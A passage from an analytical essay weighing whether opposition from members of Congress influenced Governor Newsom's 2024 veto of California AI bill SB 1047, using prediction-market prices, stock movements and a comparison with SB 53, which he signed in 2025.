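The forecasters thought Newsom slightly more likely to accept the bill than veto it, even though eight members of Congress had already asked him to veto it and Pelosi had condemned it.

These are single readings, so they cannot show whether the members changed anyone's expectations. That would require prices from just before 15 August and just after 16 August. Even those would be hard to interpret, because the Assembly committee weakened the bill on the same day that the eight members published their letter. The amendments should have raised the bill's chances of a signature and the letter should have lowered them, so two large effects could have cancelled out and left the price unchanged.

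The bill's chances moved much more clearly a month later. On Polymarket, a site where people bet money on events, they fell from 46 to 20 percent on 17 September, when Newsom publicly worried about the bill's chilling effect, according to TheZvi. The Legislature had already passed the bill, so the price was a direct estimate of what he would do.

The 46 percent is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of either extreme account. If Pelosi's statement had obviously finished the bill, or if everyone knew that Newsom would never sign it, people betting a month later should have given it far less than an even chance. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, thought the veto was obvious after the September remarks and dismissed the prediction markets as poorly informed, perhaps because too few people were trading. He may have been right. Traders also could not have known what Pelosi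 or Conway said to Newsom in private, so a high price does not rule out that Newsom had already decided.

Newsom's own remarks moved the price more than any other event in the published accounts. The members could have influenced those remarks, since he had been hearing from opponents for weeks. But he was repeating a concern about innovation that he had held for years.

The same episode is a rough test of the economic fears that he shared with the members. TheZvi found no substantial movement in technology stocks on 17 September or on the first trading day after the veto, and concluded that investors did not expect the bill to do much harm to the AI industry. However, the test can detect only a large effect. If the bill would have reduced the chipmaker Nvidia's value by 4 percent, a fall of 26 percentage points in the bill's chances should have raised the share price by about 1 percent,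 which is easy to miss among a normal day's movements.

### The bill Newsom signed a year later

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. There is no public sign that the members campaigned against this bill. Eshoo and Cárdenas had left Congress, and Khanna, Pelosi and Bera praised the law two months after he signed it. On the surface, the different outcomes suggest that the members' opposition to SB 1047 influenced Newsom.

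The comparison with SB 53 does not show that the members caused the veto of SB 1047. SB 53 was much milder, which made it easier for both Newsom and the members to accept and may explain the members' silence. A fair test would need a bill as strict as SB 1047 that the members did not oppose, and the Legislature did not send Newsom one in 2025.

Newsom also had a personal stake in SB 53. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) said the law built on the report he had commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Signing it let him keep his promise to find a better approach and take some credit for the law.

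The comparison is more useful for judging the reasons Newsom gave in 2024. SB 53 placed its main duties on "the largest AI companies", in the words of Senator Scott Wiener's office when the bill passed. Newsom had complained that a law limited to the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, yet he signed SB 53, which was also aimed at the biggest developers and had weaker safeguards. His experts' advice may have changed his mind about size, but it is at least as likely that model size had never been his main objection, and that SB 1047's liability provisions and the opposition to the bill mattered more.

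Newsom was consistent on the role of the states. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) welcomed "state-level oversight" of advanced AI. Lofgren and Eshoo had asked California to leave that subject to Congress, but this part of their case evidently never persuaded him.

SB 53 also limits the claim that Newsom was never likely to sign SB 1047. He was willing to regulate the developers of frontier models without waiting for Washington once the bill was milder and had the support of respected experts. Li had opposed SB 1047, but she helped lead the group whose recommendations went into SB 53. The change is equally consistent with Newsom being reluctant to act against people he trusted, including Pelosi and Li, and with his having wanted a weaker law from the start.
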